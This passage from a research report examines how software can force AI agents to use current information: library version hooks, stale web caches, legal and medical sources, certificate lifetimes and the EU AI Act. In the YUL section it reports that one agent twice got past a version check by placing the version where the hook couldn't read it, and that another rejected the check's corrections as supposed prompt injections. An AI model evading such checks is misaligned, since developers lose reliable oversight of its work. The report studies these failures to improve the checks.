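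*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) uses informative refusals for agents that edit the same files. A refused agent receives the current text and a list of what has changed since it last read the file. The system then briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's edits. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) covers risky actions that need a person's approval. The server stores a fingerprint of the data when the agent prepares the action and compares it with the current data's fingerprint just before execution. If they differ, the server refuses the action, and the agent has to prepare it again and get a new approval.

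### Blocking outdated libraries

For software libraries, the entitled source is a public registry that lists every release. *YUL* checks it through a hook, a program that runs before each of a coding agent's tool calls and can block the call:

1. The agent tries to save a file that lists the libraries a project needs, or runs a command that installs a particular version.
2. YUL looks up the latest release of each library in its registry.
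3. If an entry rules out the latest release, or the library doesn't exist, YUL blocks the call and explains what to change.
4. The agent tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt.

YUL rejects version 1.26.4 of the Python library numpy when the latest is 2.5.4. It also rejects the entry `pandas<3` when version 3.0.6 exists, but it accepts `pandas>=2`, which allows the newest release.

The researchers gave two agents 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a library, and ran each task three times with YUL and three times without. They left out runs in which the agent didn't use the expected library.

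| | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated version without YUL | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 54 of 139 runs (39%) |
| GitHub Actions (automated jobs on GitHub) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java libraries) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| npm and PyPI (JavaScript and Python libraries) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 31 |
| Outdated attempts that YUL corrected | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

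Most of the difference between kinds of library comes from their tools. JavaScript and Python have install commands that fetch the newest release by default, and the agents generally used them. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents typed version numbers from memory. Looking up the version didn't always help. DeepSeek twice consulted an outdated search index for Java libraries.

"Outdated" in these tests means only that a newer release exists, so the 29% and 39% don't measure how often the agents chose an insecure version. Some old versions were deliberate choices. For example, both agents picked an old release of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on a very old version of Java.

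YUL failed to correct five runs. In two, Opus bypassed the check by putting the version in a part of the file that YUL couldn't read. In another, the agent needed an older release for compatibility. In the remaining two, DeepSeek mistook YUL's message for a prompt injection. Its training data didn't include version 7 of the tool, so it concluded that version 7 didn't exist. A model's stale knowledge can therefore make it reject the correction. Opus never called YUL's messages prompt injections, probably because Claude Code instructs its model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user.

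The paper describes YUL as a guarantee that agents never use outdated libraries, a claim that is too strong given these failures. It reports no figures for added time or text processing, although every blocked call requires at least one lookup and another attempt by the model. It also does not specify what YUL does when a registry is unreachable.

### When a website's instructions have no force

A registry responds when YUL queries it, and a server can reject a write, but the owner of an ordinary web page can only attach instructions, such as how long software may keep a copy. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI search services follow such instructions. They put pages on their own servers, asked the services about them, changed the pages, and asked again.

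OpenAI's service reused its copy of a page for about 30 minutes under all 19 settings tested. xAI's never fetched a page again during the 80-minute test. Anthropic's began to follow `no-store`, an instruction not to keep a copy, in mid-October 2026, but still ignored the other instructions. None of the three checked with a server whether its copy was still valid. After a page changed, OpenAI's answers could remain outdated for about half an hour, and Anthropic's and xAI's for a day or more.

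This undermines currency checks that rely on such services. Suppose a developer's software requires an agent to look up a price again before every purchase. If the agent uses its vendor's web tool, it may receive the same copy it read an hour ago, and the software will record a successful check. On public counters that only go up, OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven, while Google's were almost always current. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information* advises developers to get prices, stock levels and system status directly from the authoritative source.

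### Limiting the risk when nobody can confirm

An agent that reads thousands of websites can't get a reliable confirmation from each. FreshCache, the system in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, estimates the chance that a stored search result has changed and forbids its reuse above a limit. It stores finished answers, the lists of links behind them and the text of the linked pages. For an item of age d on a subject with half-life h, its basic version calculates

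P = 1 − 2^(−md/h)

The factor m is higher for answers than for page text because the researchers expect answers to go out of date sooner. The last column of the table applies the formula to financial and other news, which has a half-life of 15 hours.

| Stored item | m | Highest risk allowed | Oldest item the system may reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.5 | 10% | 1.5 hours |
| List of links | 1.2 | 20% | 4 hours |
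| Page text | 1.0 | 35% | 9.3 hours |

If an answer is too old, FreshCache can still skip the search by reusing the saved links, and the model writes a new answer from the linked pages. Questions about traffic or weather always get a new search.

The researchers tested this on 31,201 questions, about three quarters of them paraphrases, using pages fetched a day apart. The basic version avoided 98% of searches, and 3.3% of the reused results came from pages that had changed. A second version estimates the risk with a small neural network whose inputs also include the website and the type of question. It avoided 97% of searches with an error of 0.1%. A simpler cache with fixed lifetimes avoided 72%, with an error of 14.9%. A language model that compared the pages classified only 34.3% of the changes as ones that would have made an answer wrong.

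The savings are probably overstated. When the researchers ran each type of question separately, the basic version avoided no searches for fast-changing facts such as live scores, and no more than about 72% overall. It reached 98% only when all the questions shared one store and could reuse material saved for other types. The matching is loose enough to make this sharing a problem. In one of the paper's examples, a question about whom King Oedipus married counts as a match for one about which Beatle produced *Life of Brian*. The error rate leaves out such mismatches because it counts only pages that have changed.

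The limits also held poorly on other data. On a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, the neural version reused results for only 15.6% of questions, and 29.2% of the reused answers were wrong because they were outdated. On daily news, that error rate was 16.3% for the basic version, above its 10% limit for answers. A model can't skip FreshCache's rule, but the rule limits an estimate, which can be wrong. The rule also applies the same limit whatever the possible loss, unlike the rule for rechecking memories.

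### Law and medicine

A library's version appears in the file that YUL inspects, but an agent's action may not show which legal rule the agent relied on. Suppose parliament raised the income limit for housing benefit last month, and an agent rejects a claim because the applicant earns more than the old limit. The agent's call to the benefits system contains only the claim number and the decision, so software that checks the call cannot determine which limit the agent used.

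The benefits office could make the agent name the provision and its version, and could block the call if that version wasn't in force on the relevant date. The agent might still cite the new provision while reasoning from the old limit. For a simple numerical rule, it would be safer to keep the limit in a database and let ordinary software apply it.

Only the legislature or someone it has authorised can change a statute's wording. But official databases can lag behind amendments, and a court can change what a provision means without changing the text. A check can ensure that an agent received the official text for a given date, but not that it applied the law as courts now read it.

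Medical recommendations are harder still to check, because several organisations issue them. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended that women start breast screening at 40. The American Cancer Society's guideline said 45, with the option to start earlier, and the health service in England invited women from 50. An agent that recommends 50 may be out of date, or it may be following English practice, and comparing dates doesn't show which. A new trial can also cast doubt on a recommendation years before any organisation revises it.

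A hospital can make a currency check enforceable by putting someone in charge of deciding which information is current. For instance, its medicines committee could adopt one dose table, and the prescribing software could refuse any dose above the limit in that table. But the software can enforce only the hospital's own table. If the committee is slow to adopt a higher limit, the software will keep refusing doses above the old one, even when the doctor has read the new advice.

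| | Permission | Library version | Statute | Medical recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled source | The person or office that granted it | The registry, for releases | The legislature for the text, courts for its meaning | None, unless an institution chooses one |
| Status that software can read | Yes, if the system records withdrawals | Yes | Dates for the text, seldom for its interpretation | Rarely |
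| No way round the check | Achievable at the service that carries out the action | Mostly, apart from unusual files | Only if the action has to name the rule | Only for structured orders, such as prescriptions |
| Check and action in one step | Yes in one database, with a short delay across several | No, but the gap is usually short | Possible in an official filing system | Possible in prescribing software |
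| Sensible rule if the source is down | Refuse | Wait, or keep the version already in use | Pass the case to an official | Pass the case to a clinician |
| Overall | Enforceable | Largely enforceable | Partly enforceable | Enforceable only against a chosen source |

The permission column depends on the service's owner installing commit-time authorisation. Even then, software can't act on a grantor's change of mind until the grantor records it.

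### Will people switch strict checks off?

Many engineers would expect people to disable a strict check soon, because it would keep interrupting their work. This expectation has some support, since version checks and simple monitors of stored skills both react to many harmless changes.

Web browsers' checks for revoked certificates are a well-known example of a check that was not strictly enforced. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. If a thief steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, and a browser could check with the issuer before opening the site. But browsers usually opened the site anyway if the issuer didn't respond, because otherwise a fault at one issuer would have made thousands of sites unreachable. An attacker able to intercept the connection could often block the check as well, so it was least reliable during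 an attack, when it was most needed. Google turned these online checks off by default in Chrome in 2012 and began sending browsers a list of selected revoked certificates.

The industry has since moved towards certificates that expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime in stages. It was 398 days at the time of the vote, fell to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 47 days in March 2029. If thieves steal keys at random moments, the average time left on a certificate with the maximum lifetime falls from 199 days to about 24. A browser can check an expiry date without contacting anyone, so an attacker can't defeat the check by blocking a connection. However, shorter lifetimes mean that websites have to renew their certificates automatically, and a long fault at an issuer would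 eventually take sites offline.

Short-lived permissions for agents work the same way. Someone still has to decide what an agent should do during an outage, but the outage matters only when a permission is due for renewal. AWS recommends that an agent that can't retrieve current information fall back on its model's built-in knowledge and tell the user that this may be out of date. That is reasonable for a question about opening hours, but for a payment it would repeat the browsers' mistake, because the money may be gone before any user reads the warning.

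A strict rule also needs a quick way to detect that a source is working again. Chen and colleagues made test pages return an error and then repaired them. Anthropic's service never retried the repaired pages during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours. An agent that must stop until it has confirmed a page could therefore stay blocked long after the page is back.

### Changing everything on the same day

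Aviation shows that people will accept a strict rule if they can plan for it. International rules divide the calendar into 28-day cycles. Countries publish changes to routes, radio beacons and landing procedures weeks in advance, and the changes take effect together on the first day of a cycle. Companies that supply navigation databases use that time to prepare a new edition, and each edition has a known expiry date.

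The US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots calls for a current database for landing approaches that use satellite navigation. If the database has expired, the pilot may instead verify that nobody has amended the procedure since. This gives pilots a safe alternative when an update is late, so they have less reason to ignore the rule. Changes that can't wait for the next update cycle reach pilots as separate notices.

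The system works because the authorities that control the facts have agreed to change them on fixed dates. A company could do the same with its internal rules. For example, it could change spending limits only on the first of each month and have its agents' software reject last month's edition. This wouldn't work for a withdrawn approval, a newly discovered security hole or a new medical finding, which can't wait for a scheduled date.

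### When the newest version is the dangerous one

A check that always requires the newest version can cause harm. In early 2024, a trusted maintainer of xz, a compression tool used on many Linux systems, put a hidden back door into its two newest releases. A rule like YUL's would have rejected the older releases, which were safe, and recommended a compromised one.

Some teams use a cooldown, waiting several days before adopting a new release so that others have time to find problems. The wait also delays fixes for known security holes. A team could let security fixes through at once, but an attacker could then label a malicious release a security fix. *YUL* mentions tools that block packages listed in a database of known malware, but these tools help only after someone has discovered the attack.

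It would be better to check whether the source still lists a version as safe than whether that version is the newest. An owner can then withdraw a faulty release and make the previous one current again, as the operators did in the GitHub example. A library check like this would accept an older version that its maintainers still support and that has no known vulnerabilities. It would cause fewer compatibility problems than YUL, but it would miss vulnerabilities that nobody has reported yet.

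### Who could require such checks

The owner of the service that carries out an action is best placed to enforce currency checks. A bank can reject every payment that lacks a current approval, whichever model the customer's agent uses, and the Welsh health service's rule for updates works the same way. The owner also bears some of the consequences of mistakes. A company that only supplies the agent has less control, because its customers can connect the agent to services that check nothing.

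Standards bodies can define how a check works, but they often can't make anyone use it. Conditional writes have been available since the 1990s but remain optional. Browsers, however, enforce the limits on certificates by rejecting any certificate that breaks them. The Model Context Protocol has no comparable way to enforce its time-to-live, since client software can ignore it and still connect.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that could apply to stale knowledge, though it doesn't mention currency checks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to monitor them and, if they control the input data, to make sure it is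 relevant to the system's purpose.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and decisions on public benefits, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the Act's current consolidated text for the dates that apply.

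A regulator could reasonably argue that an agent isn't accurate enough if it decides benefit claims using a repealed income limit. These duties don't apply to most coding agents and office assistants, because they fall outside the high-risk categories. Any check on those agents depends on the companies that build them or own the services they use.
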